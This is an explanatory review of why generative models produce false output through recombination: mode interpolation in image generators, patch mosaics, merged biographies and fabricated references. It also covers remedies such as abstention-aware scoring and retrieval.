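Researchers had described a similar problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass. The numbers usually come from a bell-shaped distribution, which has no gaps, so one can change any list into any other in tiny steps. The network is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the numbers makes only a tiny change in the image. If two lists give images in separate clusters, some list on the path between them must give an image that belongs to neither cluster.

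*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains this in terms of connected spaces, which are spaces that do not fall into separate pieces. The generator is a continuous function with a connected input space, so its outputs also form a connected space. The real images form several separate pieces, so the generator cannot match them exactly. According to *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020), this is true whatever learning algorithm is used.

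The argument shows that in-between images must exist, but they could still be very rare. Suppose a generator turns one random number z, drawn from the standard bell curve, into a value near 1 or 2 with equal probability. If the gap runs from 1.15 to 1.85, the output must rise by 0.7 to cross it. If the output can change at most L times as fast as z, it stays in the gap over a range of z at least 0.7/L wide. This range is in the middle of the bell curve, where the density is about 0.4, so the probability of an output in the gap is at least about 0.28/L. This minimum is about 2.8% for L = 10 and 0.28% for L = 100.

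*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this trade-off. The generated distribution must differ from the real one by an amount that depends on the distance between the clusters and on the Lipschitz constant L, which measures how steep a function can be. A large L would allow a closer match, but developers often limit L to keep training stable. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) also proves an upper limit on the share of a GAN's output that can be realistic. A generator can avoid the gap by leaving out a cluster, but then it never produces some real kinds of image.

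Salmona and colleagues also report from their experiments that diffusion models do not have this limitation, which seems to contradict Aithal and colleagues. But a diffusion model applies its network many times, and many gentle steps can combine into a very steep function. For example, ten steps that each double a small difference multiply it by 1,024. Diffusion models may therefore leave far fewer samples in the gaps than GANs do, but still leave some. Aithal and colleagues generated 100 million numbers to see the gaps clearly, and a smaller test could easily miss such rare errors.

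The sampling method also matters. DDPM, the original method, adds a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM, a popular faster method, adds none, so the starting noise determines the result. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that DDIM samples more often stop near the midpoint between two clusters, and that fresh noise can help a sample move away from it.

### Mosaics of training patches

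The true score in Aithal and colleagues' control described the whole distribution, including numbers the model had never seen. A real training set is finite, and the score that best fits it can only reproduce training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. At each step, this score pulls the noisy image towards every training image, weighting each by the probability that the noisy image came from it. As the noisy image moves closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and the pull towards it strengthens, until it has all the weight.

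A diffusion model can therefore produce something new only because its network fails to learn this score exactly. Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. First, the calculation for each pixel uses only a patch of nearby pixels, a property called locality. Second, the same filters apply everywhere, so the network has little information about where in the image a patch lies.

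They calculated the best possible score under these two restrictions. That score still pulls each patch of the noisy image towards the training patches it resembles, but patches far apart can be pulled towards different training images, and a training patch can appear in a new position. The resulting image is a mosaic of pieces from many training images.

In the simplest example, the training set has just two images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the final image can be any pattern in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the patch around it. Black and white stripes two pixels wide are possible, because six of the nine pixels in every patch, including the centre, have the centre pixel's colour. A single black pixel on white is ruled out because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. In each training image all the pixels match, but a patch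 is too small to enforce this across the whole image.

To test the theory on real networks, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as trained convolutional models and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The only quantity they had to measure from the trained networks was the patch size at each stage. On four sets of small images, the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and network. The theory also reproduced specific mistakes the networks made, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one sleeve did not account for how many others there were.

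Predicting individual mistakes is stronger evidence than explaining them afterwards. But many image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect each other. For a model with attention, the median r² fell to about 0.77, still higher than the 0.48 for a theory in which the model only memorises. The model's images often looked as if it had cut a coherent object out of the mosaic.

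Kamb and Ganguli's theory could also explain Aithal and colleagues' repeated squares. If the top and bottom of a column develop separately, each may produce a square. Both explanations predict this error, so the shapes experiment cannot show which is correct.

### Rules that connect distant parts of an image

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why image generators draw clear letters but arrange them into nonsense. In one test, each training image showed 8 or 16 parentheses, with an even number of each kind. Any smaller group of the symbols looks random, so the rule can be detected only by looking at all of them together. A model that draws each symbol independently breaks the rule half the time. With 16 symbols, the model never did better than this during training. With 8, it eventually memorised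 the training images, but 25% of its output still broke the rule.

Another test used images of four handwritten digits, in which the top two added up to the same number as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 follow this rule, and the researchers kept 200 of these out of the training data. A U-Net (a common convolutional design, here with attention) followed the rule in 20.6% of its images, and a diffusion transformer followed it in about 90%. But less than 0.5% of either model's images showed a valid combination absent from the training data. The transformer had mostly learned to repeat the combinations it was trained on, as the five-word model of capitals did.

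To measure how independently the digits developed, Lu and colleagues took the network's output in one quarter of the image and calculated what share of its sensitivity was to that same quarter of the input. A network equally sensitive to the whole image would score 0.25. The U-Net's score stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's score also started high, and its accuracy rose sharply as the score fell.

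Kamb and Ganguli attribute such errors to the network's design, whereas Lu and colleagues attribute them to the training process, because they found the same bias in networks that can connect every part of an image. They also prove that a simple two-layer network starting with very small weights first learns to treat each symbol separately if every pair of symbols is statistically independent. The parentheses meet this condition exactly, but the digits do not. For example, two zeros in the top row allow only one bottom row, while a 0 and a 9 allow ten. The proof therefore explains the parentheses better than the sums. Network design also mattered in their own results, since the transformer overcame the bias and the U-Net did not.

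In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether diffusion models learn rules that relate two features of an image. For example, a pole's shadow must fall on the side opposite the sun (a coarse rule) and have exactly the right length (a fine rule). They trained models on simple drawings that obeyed both kinds of rule, then generated 2,000 images for each task. In the table, an R² of 1 would mean that the images followed the fine rule perfectly.

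| Task | Fine rule | Images without all the required elements | Images that broke the coarse rule | R² for the fine rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun, top of pole and end of shadow form a straight line | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | Lengths are proportional to distance from the left edge | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | One radius is √2 times the other | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
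| Two squares | One side is 1.5 times the other | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

Han and colleagues conclude that diffusion models learn coarse rules but miss fine ones. In the shadow task, only 10 of the 2,000 generated images came within 1% of the right proportions. A 1% threshold is strict for images 32 pixels wide, where one pixel is about 3% of the width. However, the same measuring program gave an R² close to 1 on the training images.

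The success with coarse rules is less certain than it seems, because between a quarter and two-fifths of the images failed an earlier check when the program could not find every required element. A drawing with a sun and a pole but no shadow, for example, would be a combination absent from the training data. Some of the rejected images may only have had colours that the program did not recognise. Still, the 5% of repeated shapes in Aithal and colleagues' experiment shows that diffusion models can break a coarse rule too.

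Han and colleagues also prove that a simplified network will always make some error on a rule that connects two patches, and they attribute the error to the training objective. But their network processes each patch with separate neurons that receive no input from the other patches, so it could not learn the rule under any objective. The proof is therefore weak evidence about networks that do combine information from different patches.

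All these explanations describe ways the learned score can differ from the ideal one, and more than one can apply to the same model. They imply different remedies. If smoothing causes the errors, a sharper score should reduce them. If locality causes them, the model needs connections between distant parts of the image, though those connections alone are not enough if Lu and colleagues are right.

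### When missing combinations appear

A generator trained on red cubes, red spheres and yellow spheres cannot determine whether yellow cubes are impossible or just missing from the sample. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied what generators do in such cases. They used GANs and variational autoencoders, two older types of generator, which behaved much alike.

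The first experiments tested single features. When every training image contained six dots, the generated images contained between four and nine. When the training images showed discs that were either 30% or 40% red, the models most often produced discs that were 35% red, a proportion absent from the training images. When the training discs were 30% or 90% red, the generated discs stayed in two separate clusters. Like the diffusion models, these older generators filled the gap between clusters mainly when the clusters were close together.

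Whether the models produced new combinations of features depended mostly on how many different combinations were in the training data. One dataset varied the size, position and redness of a disc, giving about 2,000 possible combinations. Models trained on 10 to 20 of these reproduced them almost exactly and added hardly any others. Models trained on around 100 still produced nearly all the training combinations, but also many new ones. A test with images of two coloured three-dimensional objects gave a similar result. The smaller version had four possible pairs of shapes and four of colours, or 16 combinations. One pair of shapes always had the same pair of colours in the training data, and the models seldom gave it any others. The larger version had nine pairs of each, or 81 combinations. There, a pair of shapes had only two pairs of colours in the training data, but the models generated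 it in all nine almost equally often.

Enlarging the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of training images. Aithal and colleagues found that more data reduced mode interpolation, but Zhao and colleagues' datasets of 100,000 to a million images already contained every permitted combination many times. Additional images only repeated those combinations and did not indicate that the missing ones were forbidden.

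Some generators recombine features less readily. *Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction* (2021) describes a model trained on photographs of faces, none of which had any of 11 pairs of attributes, such as a fringe together with brown hair. These pairs appeared in less than 1% of the model's samples, although real people can have them.

### Later tests and newer models

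Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, repeated the shapes test with 30,000 images and added two harder tests. One used 30,000 realistic renderings of a table with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and the other used 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. The models again produced wrong counts, such as two apples. Raising the sampling steps from 25 to 100 reduced errors in the artificial images, as Aithal and colleagues' results would suggest, but often did not reduce them in hands. Smoothing between clusters may therefore be only part of the reason for extra fingers.

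Fu and colleagues also found that counting errors correlated only weakly with FID, a standard quality score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. A developer could therefore improve a model's FID without making it better at generating the right number of fingers.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested Aithal and colleagues' detector on 128 newly generated hands, which people had labelled as correct or deformed. The detector separated the two groups well, but local intrinsic dimension separated them better. This measure is the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining something the model could produce. It was higher for deformed hands, as if the number of fingers had become one more thing that could vary. The finding is consistent with mode interpolation, but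 Sobieski and colleagues still describe the root causes of such errors as an open question.

Research models trained on clean data still made these errors in 2026. The evidence on large image generators is older and less exact. Han and colleagues found misplaced shadows, mismatched reflections and sunflowers facing away from the sun in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, two large models from 2024. Lu and colleagues found that both models relied heavily on local information when they drew text. Neither group measured how often the errors occurred. The models' training images may also include drawings and distorted pictures, so the errors can't be traced to accurate data. None of the experiments described here tested the leading commercial generators of 2026, which may draw hands and text much more reliably.

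*Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (October 2026) applies Aithal and colleagues' definition to video generators and describes mode interpolation as common in diffusion models.

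## How much false output in deployed systems comes from recombination?

Outsiders cannot search the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude because their developers keep most of it secret. A wrong answer from one of these systems also rarely shows where the mistake came from. If a chatbot gives the wrong birth year for a minor composer, it may have copied a misprint, given him another composer's year, or guessed. Copying the misprint repeats an existing falsehood, while the other two would be recombination errors.

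### Tracing an error to its source

To show that a falsehood is a recombination error, a researcher has to search the full training data, find the parts of the falsehood there, and confirm that the false combination doesn't appear in any wording.

Even a thorough search does not prove what caused the output. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears, but *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (2024) calls this impractical for large models. Researchers therefore test methods that need less computation on errors they have planted. In that study, they altered about 2% of 204,054 training examples for summarising articles, replacing some mentions of England, Wales, Australia and London with other places, such as China. A good method should trace the model's errors back to the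 altered examples. Recombination errors are harder to trace, since no document contains the falsehood and removing any one document may change nothing.

*HALoGEN* (2025) searched for the sources of errors by several language models, including OLMo-7B, whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. It checked whether the corpus contained the correct fact, an incorrect one (or a true one that misleads out of context), or neither. These categories do not exactly match the definition of a recombination error, but they help separate new falsehoods from copied ones.

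One test concerned software packages, which are bundles of code that a program can import. OLMo tried to import 73 different packages that do not exist, and 28 of the names (38%) appeared in its training data, Dolma. For seven other models the share was between 42% and 72%, but the researchers had to search public text collections because those models' training data is undisclosed. They read some of the matching documents for each model and found that some names belonged to a private part of someone's project and others to a function inside another package. Such a document can be accurate, but the name fails when a model uses it as a public package.

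Another test asked models to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lifetimes did not overlap. The researchers examined 100 invented meetings from each of three models, including OLMo, and found that the two names rarely occurred in the same document. Few of these false meetings can therefore have come from the data. But the question had already paired the names, so the models accepted a false combination instead of creating one. OLMo accepted the false meeting 66% of the time, and GPT-4 never did.

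A third test avoids that problem. The Llama models often gave the wrong answer when asked where a senator had studied, even though C4, a public collection of web text, contained the right one. A wrong university would be a clear recombination error if no document linked it to that senator, but C4 is only a stand-in for the models' training data.

### References made from real parts

References are easier to check than most statements because public databases record their authors, titles, journals and dates. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references that the company GPTZero had found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. One of them cited a real paper, as follows:

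| Part | In the reference | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Title | MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning | Correct |
| Three of the authors | Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Greg Durrett | Correct, but two co-authors are missing |
| Fourth author | Kyle Richardson | Did not write the paper |
| Conference | EMNLP 2023 | ICLR 2024 |

The title, the people and the conference are all real, but the reference combines them incorrectly. This has the form of a recombination error, but nobody knows whether the model's training data already contained the same mistake.

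Ansari classified 27 of the 100 references as mixtures of real and false details. Another four had a working identifier that led to a different paper. Together these make up 31% of the references, but some of them also contain invented parts, such as a title that no paper has. Ansari classified 66 others as total fabrications. Of the remaining three, two had unfilled placeholders, such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

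Even the total fabrications contain familiar material. One credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, a real journal. If journals, common names and technical phrases count as parts, most of the 66 may be recombinations too. Recombinations could therefore make up less than a third of the 100 references or nearly all of them, depending on what counts as a part.

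At least one reference may not have been new. Ansari found it in the first version of another preprint and suggests that a model learned it there, though the paper's writer could also have copied it by hand.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten commercially available models directly, so the results don't depend on what human writers copied or corrected. Naser confirmed 40,529 (58.3%) of the 69,557 references the models produced. The unconfirmed share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Unconfirmed references could be mixtures of real papers, complete inventions or real works missing from the databases, so their number doesn't show how many were recombinations. A language model with web search checked 75 references that Naser had classified as hallucinated and found that eight were real.

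The scoring also hides some of the clearest recombinations. A match earns up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference with at least 80 points counts as confirmed. A real title with the right year and entirely wrong authors scores

60 + 0 + 20 = 80,

so it would pass as a real reference.

In a much larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, but they too looked only for titles that do not exist. They compared the rate of unmatched titles with the rate before ChatGPT, since some real works are always missing from the databases. They estimated from the excess that papers in four large collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. For August 2025, the estimated rate ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91%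 on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law.

Authors listed on these false references were 22.2% less likely than those on real references to match an existing researcher, so the models probably invented some of them. Those who did match had published 68.8% more papers than authors listed on comparable real references. This suggests that models often attach well-known researchers' names to papers that do not exist, much as common associations displaced rare ones in the overshadowing experiments.

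Checking authors as well as titles would reveal more recombinations, but it would also catch human mistakes. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, identified 225 suspicious references, typically a real title with the wrong authors. The researchers treated these as candidates and counted a reference as hallucinated if it contained verifiably fabricated details and repeated manual searches found no valid record.

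*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models writing references were most accurate on the titles of real works and least accurate on DOIs, the codes that identify publications. The models were also more accurate on papers with more citations. Both results fit the theory of arbitrary facts, since a DOI cannot be inferred from the rest of the reference and a widely cited paper appears more often in the training data.

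### Two people in one biography

A false biography can consist entirely of true facts about different people. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. For each name, they gave language models five Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on those. Llama-2-13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure of the same name.

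FActScore, a standard measure, splits a text into single claims and checks each separately. It gives this biography 100% because, according to Wikipedia, each claim is true of someone called Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, then checks each group against one person's page. The difference between the two scores is the share of claims that are true of someone with that name but not of the person described.

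Human judges scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The table's last column divides the difference by the share of claims that failed D-FActScore to show roughly how much of the error came from mixing people up.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Share of wrong claims due to mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 78% |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 76% |
| Tulu-2-13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 52% |

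More than half of each model's wrong claims came from combining facts about different people. ChatGPT made fewer such errors because it usually wrote separate biographies for people who shared a name. An automatic version of the scoring found smaller differences for all three models.

These high shares come from a test designed to cause confusion. Most questions to a chatbot are not about people with shared names, and all three models date from 2023. The recombined details also came from passages in the prompt, so the errors show how models combine text they are given, not how they combine facts learned in training.

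A similar mix-up happened to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after reading online the false claim that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), Google's AI Overview had blended his biography with that of another man with the same surname. The First Nation apologised, and Google changed the results.

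MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 (Global News, *Alleged defamation*). He ended the case on 29 July (Ridder, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*), so it will not produce a court finding on how the error arose.

Models can also mix up people who don't share a name. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described the German journalist Martin Bernklau as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) explains that Copilot had attributed to Bernklau crimes whose trials he had covered as a court reporter. His name appeared with those crimes in accurate reports because he had written the reports.

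The error probably arose because Copilot kept the association between Bernklau's name and the crimes but lost how they were related. Bernklau suspected that his court reports were the source, according to The Decoder, which also found that Copilot cited several unrelated videos when asked about him later. Both Copilot and AI Overview use web pages when they answer, so neither case shows what a model learned in training.

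### Errors in answers based on supplied documents

Researchers can compare a model's summary with the source document to separate misused information from added information. This is only a partial test, because the model may also draw on its training data. *HALoGEN* analyses 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better-performing models it tested. In 83, the model had misused information in the document, and in 17 it had added outside information.

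The 83 cases include mix-ups, such as attributing one person's action to another, but also simpler misreadings. Errors about who or what was involved and errors about the action were both common. OLMo produced 11 of the 17 additions. The researchers searched a sample of relevant documents from OLMo's training data and found no support for its additions. This makes it less likely that OLMo copied them, although the sample was only ten documents per claim.

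Omissions are different, because a summary can leave out most of a document and still be true. In a related test, models rewrote text in simpler language, and researchers examined 100 unsupported claims. Of these, 49% added new information, 49% substituted information, and 7% had omissions that made the remaining text unsupported. Some claims had more than one fault. A substitution is a recombination only if the replacement comes from elsewhere in accurate text, so the 49% figure for substitutions doesn't measure source mixing either.

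*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) isolates the step of combining facts more directly. In the study, one program split text into single claims, and a language model merged the claims into a new text. The researchers examined 20 of the new texts that contained errors and found that merging had introduced the errors in five. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The researchers did not say how many of the five combined the supplied facts wrongly and how many added something new.

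These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024. Current models may handle documents better, but an average accuracy score would not show how often they still mix up sources.

### Questions about things that do not exist

*PhantomBench* deliberately recombines parts of real names and terms to make more than 60,000 concepts. For example, it joins "Battle for" and "Wagner" to name a battle that never happened. It also blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaces "nuclear" with it to make "entermolecule chemistry". It searches Dolma for each result and keeps only those that never appear there.

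They then asked models either to say whether the concept existed or to give details about it. Any answer that treated the concept as real counted as a hallucination. The table gives the rates for made-up scientific, medical and legal terms.

| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means | Asked for a date | Asked for a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
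| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

All four models were much more likely to accept a made-up term when asked what it meant than when asked if it existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually recognised that a term did not exist when asked if it did, but explained the term about a third of the time when asked what it meant. A model seems less likely to recognise a made-up term when the question assumes the term is real. Gemini did worse on made-up names of events and other specific things, accepting 29% of them even when asked whether they existed.

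Models sometimes stated falsehoods even when they declined to answer. The researchers read 64 responses in which models had declined, and 11 contained false information about related concepts. Some models also declined too often. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the six models tested on the full set, but it was relatively likely to decline questions about common, real concepts.

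The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots often avoid these errors when they search the web, because the search finds nothing. The researchers did not measure this effect. Web search may help less with rare concepts that do exist, because the search returns some results but the model has learned little about the subject.

The benchmark measures how readily models elaborate on a false combination that a user supplies. It does not measure how often models produce such combinations themselves, because the researchers created the combinations.

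### Why there is no overall share

Researchers usually classify errors by what they look like, so their categories can't be used to count recombinations. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of errors by the language model Fanar-1-9B, 58.9% of the false passages contradicted known facts, 27.4% were inconsistent with their context and 11.1% were fabrications. A wrong birth year for the composer would count as a factual contradiction whether the model had copied it, taken it from another composer or guessed it.

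The shares researchers can calculate also refer to very different groups of errors. Ansari's 31% is a share of false references that the papers' own writers and reviewers missed, while the 52–78% from Chiang and Lee's data is a share of wrong claims about people with shared names. Neither group represents the mistakes people encounter in ordinary use, and averaging the two figures would not give a meaningful estimate.

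A better estimate would require a random sample of real conversations with a model whose training data are public. Researchers would have to check each claim, search the training data for any wording of the false ones, and separate out errors that came from web pages or documents in the prompt. The result would apply only to that model and its users, and it would depend on how the researchers defined the parts being recombined.

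## What reduces these errors, and what does it cost?

Developers can reduce false output without knowing how much of it comes from recombination. True examples alone do not teach a model the limits of its knowledge. They also omit many facts and provide no way to check whether a new combination is true. Most remedies fill one of these gaps, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

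Abstaining, or declining to answer, prevents a falsehood without adding to what the model knows, but most tests of language models give no credit for it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. On such a benchmark, guessing a stranger's birthday scores better on average than abstaining, because the guess will occasionally be right.

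Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule with a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

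p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so answering pays only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, but the later version in Nature gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | 60% chance of being right | 75% chance | 90% chance |
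|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.50 | 0 |

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that one model can guess freely in a quiz and be cautious elsewhere. A fixed penalty during training does not allow this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that such a penalty sets a single confidence threshold, so developers generally have to retrain the model or choose another one when errors become more or less serious.

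### How many answers a model gives up

To measure the downside of caution, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on four leading models from 2025. The model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. If the two answers agree, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

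| Model | Right, normal | Right, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right answer it lost. It also requires running the model three times for each question. All four models score lower on ordinary accuracy with the check, which gives developers a reason not to use it.

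The method works because a model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. It cannot detect an error that the model repeats, which may happen when a common fact has displaced a rare one, as in the overshadowing experiments.

Models with equal knowledge can also differ greatly in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama must have declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, and the researchers warn that this much caution can make a model far less useful.

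The best results from late 2026 show a similar trade-off. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives its overall score as 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 and takes this as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. But if the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model must have declined about two questions in five, and most of the missing points would come from those questions rather than from falsehoods.

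### Objections to the threshold rule

The rule rewards a model for acting on its chance of being right, but the model needs a good estimate of that chance. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a rescaled version of the rule. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) proves that if less confident answers are wrong at least as often as more confident ones, a stricter threshold never raises the error rate among the remaining answers. When a model is most confident about its worst errors, a stricter threshold can make the remaining answers less reliable.

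*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that a model's internal confidence influences whether it abstains. The four models in the Nature study also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

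Smaller models may hardly respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models had responded to the option to abstain rather than to the penalty for errors. Without the instruction, some versions made inconsistent choices on up to 40% of the questions, such as abstaining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

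Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. A program prompted the model to assess whether its answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the probability exceeded t. This guaranteed that raising t never increased the number of answers released. But when the program used a conversion fitted to one quiz collection on another, it scored worse at t = 0.75 than the simple instruction.

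Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and treats small and serious errors alike. A bare refusal also helps little when a question merely lacks a detail, so *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to give a useful clarification when they decline to answer.

Other training can undo the gains. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average across two pairs of models. But in OpenAI's earlier *Introducing SimpleQA*, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than the ordinary models did. The difference may depend on whether the training rewards models for admitting ignorance.

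### Looking up the missing fact

Retrieval gives a model documents to read before it answers, usually from a search engine or a private collection. This suits arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, because the model can copy them from the page instead of recalling them, even if they appear only once in the collection. In the toy example of capitals, retrieval would give the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to a model that had learned only about Paris and Rome.

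Even with retrieval, the model still has to connect each fact to the right subject. Chiang and Lee's models had the correct passages but still combined facts about different people who shared a name. Retrieval can also bring in a page with false information, so accurate training data no longer guarantees accurate sources.

Suppose a search finds the right passage for 90% of questions about arbitrary facts, and the model uses the passage correctly 95% of the time. Misreadings then cause wrong answers to 4.5% of all questions. If the model also guesses whenever the search fails, nearly all of those guesses are wrong, and the total approaches 14.5%. Abstaining after failed searches brings it back to 4.5%. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. They add that search may not help with miscalculations, such as miscounting the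 letters in a word.

Developers can also use retrieval during training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), short answers were checked against retrieved documents, and the model received one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for an error. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that had rarely abstained before, then declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, which for a model that had been right 40% of the time would mean still being right at least 34% of the time. A model could earn full marks by declining every question. The researchers explain that Qwen3-8B didn't do this because keeping its confident answers was the easiest way to earn the reward with little change in behaviour.

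It is hard to estimate in general how much retrieval or any other remedy reduces these errors in practice. Only five of the 21 sources in the review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* were empirical studies, and their models, settings and definitions of hallucination differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results.

### Checking the result

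Some fields have a test that can reject a false combination without already containing the right answer. A proof assistant, for example, is a program that checks whether every step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It works even if the theorem is new, and regardless of how the model found the proof. Similarly, when a model writes code that imports a nonexistent package, running the code usually exposes the error at once.

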